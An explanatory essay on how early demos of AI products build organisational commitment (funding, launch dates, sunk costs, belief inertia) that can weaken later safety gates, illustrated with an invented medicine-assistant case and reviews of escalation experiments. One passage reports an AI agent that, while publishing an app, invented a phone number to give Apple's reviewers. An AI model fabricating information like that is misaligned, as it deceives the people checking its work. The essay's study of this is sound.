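# How early demos create organisational commitment that weakens later AI safety gates

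## The claim and the terms it rests on

Companies that build AI products usually demonstrate them to managers, investors or customers well before anyone has tested them thoroughly for harm. A successful demo can lead to funding, a launch date and public promises. The claim is that these early commitments make the organisation less willing to delay or cancel the product when testers later find that it can hurt people. This claim draws on research into escalation of commitment, which began with experiments in the mid-1970s on why people keep funding investments that have gone bad. It is unclear how far that research applies to AI safety, because most of it concerns projects that lose money, and an AI product can make money and still do harm.

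### An invented case

Suppose a small team at a software company is building an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. In March the team asks it twenty questions in front of the executives, and all twenty answers are quick, clear and right. By May the product has a November launch date, a budget of $11 million and a hospital chain as its first customer, and a vice-president has told the press about it. In September, with $8 million spent, testers ask the assistant 2,000 questions, and ten of the answers recommend a dangerous dose or combination of drugs. The executives must decide what to do about the November launch.

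The team could have seen no dangerous answers in March without anyone cheating. It did not draw its questions at random, but even if it had, twenty questions would have turned up no dangerous answer about nine times in ten, assuming a rate of one dangerous answer in 200. At that rate, the team would have had to ask more than 900 random questions to have a 99% chance of seeing one.

The March meeting was a demo, a showing of a system on chosen inputs, meant to convince an audience that it works. The executives saw a prototype, an early working version built to learn from or to show, which lacks much of what a released product needs. In a June 2026 article on LeadDev, a website for engineering managers, the writer listed infrastructure, evaluation, safety and compliance as areas where teams with generative AI demos tend to fall short. The writer thinks most of the gap has nothing to do with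 the model itself.

Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, gave a rough estimate of that gap in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Around 2014, Karpathy rode in an early Waymo car, found the drive perfect and thought the product was very close, but it still took a long time. His rule of thumb is that a demo that works 90% of the time has reached only "the first nine", and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He added that the gap is widest where failures are most serious. This is an engineer's impression, not a measurement, but it fits the medicine assistant, which at 99.5% has reached its second nine and is still dangerous.

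Commitment covers anything that gives the organisation or people in it more to lose by stopping, such as money, contracts, announced dates and reputations. In AI the sums can be very large. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that the developer Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. No single demo led to those agreements, but any later decision to hold back a model has to be made while they are in force.

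A safety gate is a decision point at which a system may go forward only if evidence about harm meets a stated standard. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models, includes such a gate. Signatories must say in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, normally by setting measurable tiers of model capability. They must add a safety margin to allow for tests that miss something and safeguards that users get round. They may "only proceed" with development, sale or use if they find the risks acceptable, and they must give written reasons for proceeding, including the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Each company sets its own standard and judges whether it has met it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026)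 found that practice varies a good deal. Some developers take reaching a threshold to mean "do not release", others take it to mean that more safeguards are needed, and many leave out the safety margin.

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that stopping would be better. Whether the executives would be escalating if they kept to November depends on whether there is such evidence, which isn't obvious.

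### Five links

The claim that a demo weakens a later gate packs together five smaller ones.

1. The demo raises belief. The audience comes away thinking that the product works better, or stands nearer to release, than twenty answers can support.
2. Belief brings money, promises and careers. The company sets the budget and the date, and people stake their names on both.
3. Someone finds harm later. Timing matters here: had the testers found the same ten answers in February, acting on them would have cost very little.
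4. The organisation discounts the warning or loses it. A tester may soften it, a manager may keep it off the agenda, or the executives may hear it in full and decide that patients will ask a pharmacist anyway.
5. The gate gives way in its standard, its timing or its authority. The company may narrow what counts as "dangerous", move the remaining tests to after the launch, or hand the decision to the vice-president who announced the product.

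Each link can fail on its own. An audience may discount a demo; Karpathy says he is "extremely unimpressed" by demos of anything. A company may like a demo but release money only in stages, which preserves what economists call a real option, the right to continue or abandon the project once more is known. Testers may find the harm before the budget exists. Executives may take the warning seriously, or they may dismiss it and still be stopped by the gate. If each step followed from the one before four times in five, the whole chain would occur about one time in three. So strong evidence for one link, such as evidence that spending makes people reluctant to quit, only weakly supports the claim as a whole.

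Companies also release harmful products for reasons other than commitment to an early demo, such as tests that missed the harm, a rival about to launch, or indifference. The claim predicts cases where a brilliant demo is followed by a bad release, but such cases would be fairly common even if the claim were false, because nearly every product has had a demo.

Commitment can weaken a gate even when nobody makes an error of judgement. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear industry executive who explained that the way to get past opponents of new plants was to start building before they noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". The licence hearing would still take place with the same formal powers, but he expected that it would be unable to stop the plant. His remark doesn't show that the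 method worked, only that people in industry have understood how spending can weaken a gate well enough to plan to use it.

Commitment can also build less visibly, through the choice of question to be decided at a gate. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of a company called RobotCorp. The authors began with a decision about whether to deploy, then recast it as a project review of whether the company should invest more in safety controls and evidence, with deployment left to a later gate. They think such recasting is typical of practice. In their example, the decision-maker is the head of product development, and the stated purpose is to speed up product development. The recast question is sensible and easy to answer with a yes, but each yes adds spending and expectation before anyone has to answer the harder question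 about release. Rosenbacke and colleagues have a similar worry. They describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and want the record to cover the earlier ones "that made it inevitable".

### When going on is right

Calling a decision to continue a mistake requires some idea of what the right decision would have been. The standard rule looks only forward. Go on only if

B − C − H > S

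where B is the expected future benefit of releasing the product, C is the cost still to come, H is the expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then summed), and S is the value of stopping. S means the best that could follow from not releasing now. That may be abandoning the product and moving the staff elsewhere, less any penalties for broken contracts, or it may be holding the release while the team makes repairs.

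Here is the medicine assistant in September, with invented figures in millions of dollars.

| Option | Future benefit | Future cost | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in November | 12 | 3 | 10 | −1 |
| Hold for repairs, launch in May | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Abandon | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best alternative to launching is worth 4 and the launch is worth −1, so the company should hold the release.

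The table leaves out the $8 million already spent because it is a sunk cost, meaning money, time or effort that no later decision can recover. Arkes and Blumer explain the point with two friends who have tickets to a football game when a blizzard begins. The one who won his ticket decides to stay at home, while the one who paid twelve dollars insists on going so as not to waste the money. But the twelve dollars are gone whether or not he goes, and a sum that is the same under every option cannot help him choose between them. In *The Green Book 2026*, its guide to appraising public spending, HM Treasury (2026) accordingly tells officials to leave sunk costs out.

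Suppose the executives mistakenly count the $8 million as a loss from abandoning the project. Abandoning then scores −7, worse than the November launch. Holding for repairs still scores highest because it also avoids that charge. The classic sunk cost mistake biases executives against cancelling a project. But a safety gate more often requires a delay, and to wrongly reject one, they would have to misjudge something else, such as the size of the harm or the cost of waiting.

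In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that people often have good reason to take sunk costs into account, because past spending carries information, affects reputation, and leaves less money and time for anything else. For instance, a firm known for dropping products may lose customers, which raises the cost of stopping. These reasons are consistent with the rule, since in each case the past counts only because it bears on what is still to come. HM Treasury similarly says officials should count the value that resources already paid for could have if sold or used elsewhere.

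H is harder to fill in than the table suggests. Ziosi and colleagues point out that harms such as discrimination are hard to estimate clearly, and that there is no relevant historical record for loss of control over an AI system. This is one reason to give the gate its own standard instead of relying on a single sum at the end, because a good demo inflates B, and a large enough B can outweigh almost any H. Some developers still consider benefits at the gate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's frontier safety framework, a published policy on which test results require safeguards, delay or a halt. After reviewing the evidence, the company's leaders will ask for more testing, ask for more safeguards, or approve the release. The company promises to stop development where it cannot mitigate a "critical" risk, and it also considers it important to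 weigh the technology's benefits. This policy is defensible, but it allows early enthusiasm to influence the decision.

### Why persistence does not prove error

An organisation that continues a project despite bad news may be escalating, or it may be right to continue. *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, describes the dispute. Most researchers treat persistence as a decision error, driven by the need to justify earlier choices. Bowen had argued that bad news shows failure only to someone who already has a credible standard to compare it with, and that large, uncertain ventures often lack one. The paper's computer model simulates a project manager who keeps updating expected costs and benefits. The simulated manager made no decision error but still behaved in a way that an observer would call escalation.

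Radzicki and colleagues used EXPO 86, the world's fair in Vancouver, as their test case. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion and its expected operating loss passed $300 million, while the provincial premier, William Bennett, defended it throughout. Other scholars had made it a textbook example of escalation. Bennett told Radzicki and colleagues that the fair was meant from the start to bring tourism, Pacific trade and new infrastructure, so an operating loss did not prove it had failed. Bennett is not the best witness to the fair's original purpose, because he had staked his career on it, but nobody can refute his account from the budget alone.

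Knowing the outcome does not settle such cases either. IESE Insight's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* compares Concorde with Apple's Lisa. Britain and France kept funding Concorde, a supersonic airliner, as the evidence against it mounted. The Lisa, a $10,000 computer, flopped in 1983, but its windows and icons reappeared in the Macintosh a year later. Halfway through, the two projects could have looked much alike to an accountant.

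If error needs a prior standard, as Bowen argues, an organisation can make its later conduct checkable by writing down before the demo how many dangerous answers it will tolerate. Waiting until afterwards to define "acceptable" removes that check. Without a written standard, the next best comparison is with the judgement of people who see the same evidence and have nothing invested in the project.

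### Failing projects and harmful successes

Most escalation research studies projects that are failing to meet their own goals. A typical example is the runaway project, which far exceeds its budget or schedule and continues without reaching its aim. *De-Escalating IT Projects* cites a finding by Keil, Mann and Rai that 30–40% of IT projects show some degree of escalation. Much of the remaining research consists of experiments by psychologists, according to *Early termination of failing projects*, a review of the field. In all this work, the bad news is that benefits are lower or costs higher than hoped, and an organisation that persists mainly harms itself.

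The hospital chain still wants the medicine assistant and the revenue forecast has not changed, but the testers' findings concern H, which patients would bear. Ziosi and colleagues describe the same split between two families of standards. General risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while product safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A product that does well under the first definition can still do badly under the second.

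If the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and refunds, the November launch is now worth 7 to it (12 less 3 less 2), while holding for repairs is worth 4.8. The company could therefore choose to launch without being swayed by sunk costs or misreading a probability, so neither error is needed to explain the decision. HM Treasury asks officials to count costs to households and businesses as well as to the public purse, but a private company has no such instruction unless one is set by law or by its own gate.

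Executives who had convinced themselves that the harm was a fifth of its true size would arrive at exactly the same figures. A biased company and a self-interested one can therefore look identical from outside, though they need different remedies. An outside reviewer may help the biased company, while the self-interested one needs someone to make it pay for the harm. A runaway project tends to run short of money or patience eventually, but a harmful product that sells well brings in more of both, so the market won't necessarily correct either company.

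## How a successful demo affects the reading of later evidence

When the executives decide whether to launch the medicine assistant in November, they should give its flawless March demo almost no weight compared with the testers' safety report. Whether they do depends on how people combine an early good impression with later bad news. Researchers have studied this in some detail for ordinary products but hardly at all for AI.

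### How a demo differs from a test

Demonstrators and testers choose tasks for different purposes. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ways of picking a small number of tasks for testing an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. A tester may want tasks that give a good estimate of how often the agent succeeds, or tasks that expose its failures as early as possible. A demonstrator wants tasks that the agent will get right, and can find plenty of them even for a weak agent. On the hardest of the study's ten sets of tasks, the median agent failed 76.7% of the time, so it still succeeded nearly a quarter of the time.

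Demonstrators and testers also count different things as failures. At a demo, a failure is a frozen screen, a long pause or an answer the audience can see is wrong. A fluent answer containing a dangerous dose would pass unless somebody in the room knew the right dose. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, and it did so with only one avoidable human intervention. When they read the logs, they found that the agent had invented a phone number to give to Apple's reviewers, which someone who saw only the finished app would not have known.

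People who demonstrate business software also sometimes simulate functions that do not exist yet, or keep to a path through the program that happens to work. They can be quite open that a demo is a performance. Wagner and Capucciati (1996), in *Demo or Die*, describe a demo they designed at the software company SunSoft as "primarily a marketing tool, not a product". Buyers generally know that a demo is staged, but they still don't know how much is missing from it.

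Demonstrations of safety have the same problem. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a diesel train at a hundred miles an hour into a flask of the kind it used to carry spent nuclear fuel. According to Discover, the flask did not release its contents. Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote the Board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, who told the cameras that if people did not accept this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything". The test was good evidence that such a flask could survive such a crash, but much weaker evidence about a long fire or a badly closed lid, and the Board had chosen the conditions. The Board had also run instrumented impact tests under international test conditions, but the test that millions of people saw on television was the train crash.

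In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, Collins, a sociologist of science, says that "distance lends enchantment". He means that the further people are from scientific work, the more decisively right or wrong it looks to them, so outsiders can be more certain than insiders. The engineers on the medicine team know which questions they avoided in March, but the executives don't.

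A demo can still be strong evidence that a system is able to do something. Kapoor and colleagues value best-case demonstrations because they give early warning of abilities that may soon be common, though they show little about what to expect on a typical attempt. Twenty good answers on stage cannot prove that an assistant won't give a dangerous one, even though a single dangerous answer would prove that it can. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) reserves the word "usable" for systems that behave predictably across situations, inputs and time.

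Tests also have faults. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can optimise a system for any task precise enough to grade automatically, and that test questions leak into training data. So a reviewer should treat a test result, too, as evidence of a certain strength rather than as the truth.

### How much a demo should change a reviewer's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong each piece of evidence is. Suppose a reviewer starts out 80% sure that the assistant is safe. A safe system gives a successful demo 95% of the time, losing the other 5% to frozen screens and the like, and an unsafe one succeeds 90% of the time. The 90% is roughly the medicine assistant's own chance of getting through twenty random questions. After a successful demo,

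P(safe) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

The demo has moved the reviewer by one percentage point, because it was almost as likely to succeed either way.

Now a tester runs a test that flags 60% of unsafe systems and 5% of safe ones, and it flags the assistant. If the demo and the test are independent once we know whether the system is safe,

P(safe) = (0.81 × 0.05) / (0.81 × 0.05 + 0.19 × 0.60) ≈ 0.26

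A second reviewer came out of the same demo 98% sure. After the same flag, this reviewer is still about 80% sure:

P(safe) = (0.98 × 0.05) / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.60) ≈ 0.80

The second reviewer responded correctly to the flag but had overreacted to the demo in March. Going from 80% to 98% would have been right only if safe systems were about twelve times as likely as unsafe ones to give a successful demo. The flag is twelve times as likely to come from an unsafe system as from a safe one. In effect, the reviewer treated the demo and the test as equally informative, so the two cancelled out and the reviewer returned to 80%.

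In September, reviewers can also make the mistake of belief inertia, giving the flag too little weight because they already think well of the product. The table adds a reviewer who treats a flag as only twice as likely to come from an unsafe system as from a safe one, and another who makes both this mistake and the earlier one. The last column assumes that a further, independent test also flags the assistant.

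| Reviewer | Sure it is safe after the demo | After one flag | After two flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both correctly | 81% | 26% | 3% |
| Overrates the demo | 98% | 80% | 25% |
| Underrates the flags | 81% | 68% | 51% |
| Makes both mistakes | 98% | 96% | 92% |

More testing eventually corrects the judgement of the reviewer who only overrated the demo. It helps far less with the reviewer who makes both mistakes, who would still be more than 90% sure after two flags.

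Laboratory experiments give some reason to expect people to overrate demos. People who don't know how a sample was selected tend to treat it as random, although they do much better when they know the exact rule. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people predicting an AI's choices expected it to choose as humans would, and particularly as they themselves would. Experienced users predicted no better. A human who answered twenty medicine questions perfectly would probably be a pharmacist, and would know a dangerous dose. An executive who reasons the same way about the assistant will infer far too much. However, these experiments did not use product demos, so applying their results to executives is a guess.

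The evidence that people underrate later news is more mixed. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) explains that people in experiments sometimes react too little to new information, and sometimes react too much because they neglect what they already had reason to believe. A reviewer could therefore overreact to the September report. Belief inertia has to be tested for in each setting, and one experiment looked for it in managers who had to decide whether to keep a new product.

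### The Quality Valve experiment

Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, set out three paths by which a manager might keep a failing product.

- **Decision Involvement Inertia.** The manager reads the bad news correctly but continues because of having made the launch decision, perhaps to avoid losing face.
- **Decision Involvement Distortion.** Having made the launch decision leads the manager to misread the bad news in the product's favour.
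- **Belief Inertia Distortion.** The manager misreads the bad news because of an existing good opinion of the product, whether or not the manager had any part in launching it.

The last of these matters most for safety reviewers because it could affect even someone who liked the product but had no stake in it.

The experiment used a business case about the fictional Quality Valve Company, which could spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved emissions valve for large trucks. An analyst's report forecast the profits and listed the factors behind them: market share (70%), the main competitor's response (22%) and market growth (8%). About two-thirds of the 142 participants were MBA students, and the rest were mid-level managers on an executive MBA programme.

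The researchers varied three things. Participants read either a positive or a very positive forecast. Some made the launch decision themselves, with the promise of a fast track to senior management if the product succeeded, and became its brand manager. Others gave their opinions anonymously to a boss who made the decision, then spent two years of the story on a different project before the company called them back. Everyone then received either negative or very negative news about the first two years of sales. Market share was well below forecast because of a production fault that the company could not fix. The market had grown faster than expected, and there was no news about the competitor. Under the analyst's new forecast, the product was worth clearly less than the guaranteed cash from dropping it and selling the machinery.

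The researchers excluded twelve people who had declined to launch or whose forecasts implied that they would have declined. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) kept the product. In an earlier study with a similar case, all 20 academic experts who saw the financial figures chose to stop.

To find out where the judgement went wrong, Biyalogorsky and colleagues modelled a manager's overall view of the product, S, as a weighted sum:

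S = Σ wₖFₖ

Fₖ is how favourable the manager thinks market factor k is, and wₖ is how much that factor matters. Write 1 for the time of the launch and 2 for the time after the bad news, and let N stand for the news. The manager first revises each factor:

Fₖ₂ = α₁Nₖ + α₂Fₖ₁ + α₃S₁

The news about market share and the old belief about market share both belong in a new belief about market share. The old overall view of the product does not, so α₃ should be zero. Next come the weights:

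wₖ₂ = β₂wₖ₁ + β₃(Fₖ₂ − Fₖ₁)

Nothing in the news bore on how much each factor mattered, so the weights should have stayed put, with β₂ at one and β₃ at zero. A positive β₃ means that managers care less about a factor once it has gone badly. Last comes the new overall view:

S₂ = γ₁N + γ₂S₁ + γ₃Σwₖ₂Fₖ₂

A manager can sensibly either adjust the old overall view to reflect the new evidence or rebuild it from the revised factors. Doing both counts the old view twice, so γ₂ and γ₃ should not both be positive.

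A made-up example with the medicine assistant shows how these biases add up. In March a reviewer gives the assistant 8 out of 10 for both safety and usefulness, weighted 70% and 30%, so it scores 8 overall. Suppose the September findings justify a 3 for safety, which would lower the overall score to 4.5. The reviewer, who still likes the product, gives it a 4 for safety and reduces the weight on safety to 60%, which raises the score to 5.6. The reviewer then lets the old score of 8 count for a quarter of the final mark, which raises it to 6.2. With a pass mark of 5, the assistant should fail, but it passes because of three adjustments, none of them large.

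The researchers found signs of bias at all three stages.

| What they estimated | Value without bias | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of old overall view on market share belief (α₃) | 0 | 0.72 (0.39) |
| Effect of old overall view on market growth belief (α₃) | 0 | 0.27 (0.10) |
| Effect of old overall view on competitor belief (α₃) | 0 | −0.08 (0.36) |
| Effect of a change in belief on a factor's weight (β₃) | 0 | 2.23 (0.64) |
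| Old overall view and rebuilt view (γ₂ and γ₃) | Not both positive | 0.25 (0.07) and 0.22 (0.04) |

The lack of an effect for the competitor fits the theory, since there was no news about the competitor to misread. The market share result is weaker than it looks, because with that standard error it is significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test. The shift in weights is clear but modest. For each point a factor fell on a nine-point scale, participants lowered its importance by roughly two points out of 100.

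Involvement in the launch had a smaller effect than most earlier research would suggest. People who had made the launch decision were more likely to keep the product, but the effect was no longer significant once Biyalogorsky and colleagues controlled for participants' updated beliefs (p = 0.12). Involvement also did not change how people revised their beliefs. The researchers concluded that belief inertia was the driving force behind escalation, and that involvement is not necessary for it.

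The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. Controlling for beliefs lowered the estimated effect of involvement only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.80, and mainly made the estimate less precise. The result is compatible with anything from a slight fall in the odds of keeping the product to a sixfold rise. So responsibility for the launch may well have had a direct effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Other experiments have found that personal responsibility increases commitment.

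The result is also difficult to apply to demos because the experiment doesn't show that improving the early evidence makes people ignore the later evidence. The very positive forecast was the closest thing in the experiment to a better demo, and people who read it were not significantly more likely to keep the product than those who read the positive one. Perhaps the two forecasts were too alike, since both persuaded nearly everyone to launch. The evidence for belief inertia comes from the opinions that participants reported, which the researchers could measure but not assign.

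### Reviewers who only watched the demo

A safety officer might attend the March demo, say that it looked excellent, and then work on something else until the company asks for a decision in September. This officer is formally independent, having approved and announced nothing, but is much like the participants who gave the boss an opinion and then moved to another project. If belief inertia works as Biyalogorsky and colleagues think, transferring the decision from the vice-president to this officer would remove the personal stake but leave the favourable opinion in place.

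The comparison is inexact because those participants had studied a detailed forecast and written down their beliefs about it. When the researchers asked a similar group how responsible they felt for the launch, the average was 5.1 on a nine-point scale, against 7.2 for people who had made the decision. This suggests that the participants were less involved than the decision-makers but still felt some responsibility. Someone who only watches a ten-minute demo may form a weaker opinion and give it up more easily. Even so, a company could easily keep at least one reviewer away from the demo, or have reviewers write down their reading of the test report before they see the product perform.

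The most closely related experiment with an AI system is more encouraging about some reviewers. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. Nineteen of the labels were correct. Some participants saw all the correct labels first and others saw all the wrong ones first, and they rated their trust after every five pictures. The researchers analysed data from 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology.

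Of the 28 experts who saw the successes first, 21 said they began with high trust and lowered it when the errors appeared. This is what a good reviewer should do, and it counts against a strong version of belief inertia. Bad first impressions lasted longer. Of the 27 experts who saw the errors first, only 8 reported a slight rise in trust as the labels improved, and 11 said they never trusted the system. The experts' final estimates of the system's accuracy also depended on the order, although they had all seen the same 40 labels.

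The novices trusted the classifier whatever the order, probably because they could not tell when it was wrong. This may be the more relevant result for the medicine company, because executives with no training in pharmacy are also novices when they watch the assistant answer questions about drugs. Their inability to correct a first impression from what they see themselves would be a bigger problem than any tendency to cling to it, so correcting it would depend on whether they believe the testers.

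Nourani and colleagues measured trust in a system that labels insect pictures, and participants did not have to decide whether to release anything. No published experiment appears to have varied an AI demo and then measured a safety decision, so the claim that demos bias safety reviewers still rests on analogy. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show some reviewers a polished demo, others a random sample of the system's answers and others nothing, then give all of them the same worrying test report and ask whether the company should launch.

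### What early prototypes are good for

Companies still have good reason to build and show things early. In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer gave people a design task with little time. Those who could build and revise several versions did better than those who could not. Prototypes reveal problems that nobody had thought of, and can do so before there is a launch date to defend.

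But the same prototype can also win funding. In *How Prototyping Can Help You to Get Buy-In*, Yan (2020) describes failing to persuade colleagues to invest in image recognition, partly because some doubted the team could do it. Yan then built a working image search in spare time and demonstrated it. The colleagues were excited, and the company began to invest in computing hardware for the work. On another occasion, Yan shared a product classifier that was 95% accurate, but people had to type a command to use it, and nobody did. After Yan added a simple web page, so many people tried the classifier at once that the server crashed. The new interest was reasonable because the web page made the classifier more useful, but the classifier was no more accurate than before. Yan also warns that a prototype does not explain why a company should build the product.

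Building several prototypes at once may keep the benefits while reducing the attachment. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, asked 33 people, mostly students, to design a web advertisement for a magazine. Everyone made five prototypes and a final version, with equal time and the same amount of feedback. One group received feedback after each prototype. The other received feedback on the first three together, then on the next two together.

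The second group's advertisements drew more clicks (445 per million showings, against 398) and better ratings from experts. The researchers drew all the feedback from a fixed list of neutrally worded statements, yet 8 of the 17 people who worked on one prototype at a time described it as negative, and none of the 16 others did. Dow and colleagues suggest that someone with a single idea hears criticism of it as criticism of themselves. They also cite Tohidi and others, who found that people hold back harsh comments more when a designer shows them one prototype than when they see several. If that holds for executives, showing them three versions of the medicine assistant might get more honest reactions than showing them one.

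*Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* likewise found that novice engineers who built prototypes in parallel had more success and explored more options. They also felt more confident, which could make them slower to accept that a product is unsafe. Neither experiment measured whether people were more willing to abandon a project, and participants probably had little attachment to a ten-minute advertisement. AI prototypes may also share flaws, since three versions of the medicine assistant built on the same underlying model might all recommend the same dangerous dose.

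## How spending, responsibility and nearness to completion add commitment

By September the medicine company has spent $8 million, its vice-president has announced the assistant to the press, and the launch is weeks away. Any of these could make the executives less willing to hold the product back. In most real projects they grow together, so a case history can rarely show which one mattered. Psychologists have tried to separate them in experiments, but the results are less settled than the phrase "throwing good money after bad" suggests.

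### Responsibility for the first decision

Barry Staw started this line of research in 1976 with a role-playing exercise, published as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. In it, 240 University of Illinois undergraduates made financial decisions for a company whose income was falling. Some chose whether the consumer or industrial products division would get an extra $10 million, while the others read that another officer had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept declining, and split a further $20 million between the two divisions.

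The students gave more money to the earlier choice if they had made it themselves. They also gave it more when it had done badly than when it had done well, and responsibility had the strongest effect after bad results. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people avoid admitting that a failing choice was a mistake by continuing to fund it.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 400 American adults online, using Staw's materials and a plan registered in advance. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

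| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| First choice did well | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| First choice did badly | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

Responsibility still increased the amount people gave, by about 0.4 standard deviations overall, close to the 0.5 in Staw's data. But bad results now made people give less, and responsibility had no more effect after bad results than after good ones. Even people who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half the money. In the bottom row, the one that matters for escalation, responsibility added about $1.4 million, which is not statistically significant after correcting for comparisons among four groups.

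These results cast more doubt on self-justification as an explanation than on the effect of responsibility itself. If people were defending themselves, responsibility should have mattered most after a failure. They may instead have invested more because they liked what they chose. People who pick a division usually prefer it from the start, while many of those who inherit a choice would have picked the other one. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) pooled the research on what causes escalation. They found that such preferences had a small effect, which they considered too weak to account for the effect of responsibility.

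Other attempts to replicate Staw's result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, found no escalation among 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into the more promising division. The sample was 50% larger than Staw's, so chance is not a very good explanation. But Staw had asked the people who made the first choice to write down their reasons, and the 2021 study left this step out. Białek and colleagues thought it made the test harder to interpret, partly because explaining a choice also helps people remember the facts. Giving reasons might also be part of what commits people to a choice. If so, the vice-president, who has been explaining the assistant to colleagues and reporters for months, is more like Staw's students than like the Polish participants. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*,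 an entry in an online record of replications, lists another attempt from 2022 with mixed results.

These participants all allocated imaginary money. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, redesigned the exercise under the rules of experimental economics, which normally require real payments. People reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had made the original investment. This partly supports Staw, though a safety report need not come with a financial loss.

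*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023) provides clearer support. In one experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds of simplified poker against a computer, with a bonus of up to €7.80 depending on how well they played. They placed every bet themselves in half the rounds, while the computer placed the early bets for them in the rest. At the same risk of losing, players were more likely to go on betting if they had placed the earlier bets themselves, and two further experiments gave the same result. But players who had not placed the earlier bets more often made the opposite mistake of folding hands worth playing. A newcomer at a safety gate might likewise stop a product that ought to go ahead.

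### Money already spent

In the best-known demonstration of the sunk cost effect, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running a company that had put $10 million into developing an aircraft that radar cannot detect. With the project 90% complete, a rival started selling a plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last tenth of the money to finish. In another group, only 10 of 60 (17%) said they would spend $1 million to start the same project from nothing against the same rival.

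Arkes and Blumer also rewrote the story so that the company belonged to somebody else, and 37 of 58 students (64%) wanted it to finish the plane. That was fewer than when the company was their own, but far more than would have started afresh, so personal responsibility cannot be the whole explanation. In another version, students estimated the plane's chance of financial success. Those whose company had already invested put it at 41%, and the others put it at 34%. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate caused the wish to continue or was an excuse for it.

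Another experiment used real money. A university theatre sold its first 60 season tickets at three randomly assigned prices: the full $15, $2 off or $7 off. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets each, against 3.3 in both discount groups. Because the prices were random, the groups should have been equally keen on the plays. However, the difference was significant only on a one-sided test and had disappeared by the second half of the season. It is also odd that $7 off had no more effect than $2 off, if the size of the sunk cost is what counts.

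Arkes and Blumer think people dislike appearing wasteful. They also draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses, in which each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a gain of x million dollars feels worth √x and a loss of x feels like −√x. A company has spent $8 million on a project and has nothing to show for it. For $3 million more, it has a 20% chance of earning $11 million, which would recover everything, and an 80% chance of earning nothing. This is a bad bet, since it returns $2.2 million on average. A manager who has put the $8 million out of mind would see this:

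- Stop: 0
- Go on: 0.2 × √8 − 0.8 × √3 ≈ −0.82

This manager stops. One who is still counting from the start of the project would see something else:

- Stop: −√8 ≈ −2.83
- Go on: 0.2 × 0 − 0.8 × √11 ≈ −2.65

The second manager goes on, because after a loss of eight, three more hardly hurts and getting back to zero is very attractive.

The same habit could make an executive resist a delay as well as a cancellation. In the figures for the medicine assistant, leaving aside the harm to patients, a November launch would bring in $9 million after further costs and a May launch $5 million. Subtracting the $8 million already spent leaves a $1 million profit for November and a $3 million loss for May. An executive who keeps a running account of the project would see holding it for repairs as turning a profit into a loss.

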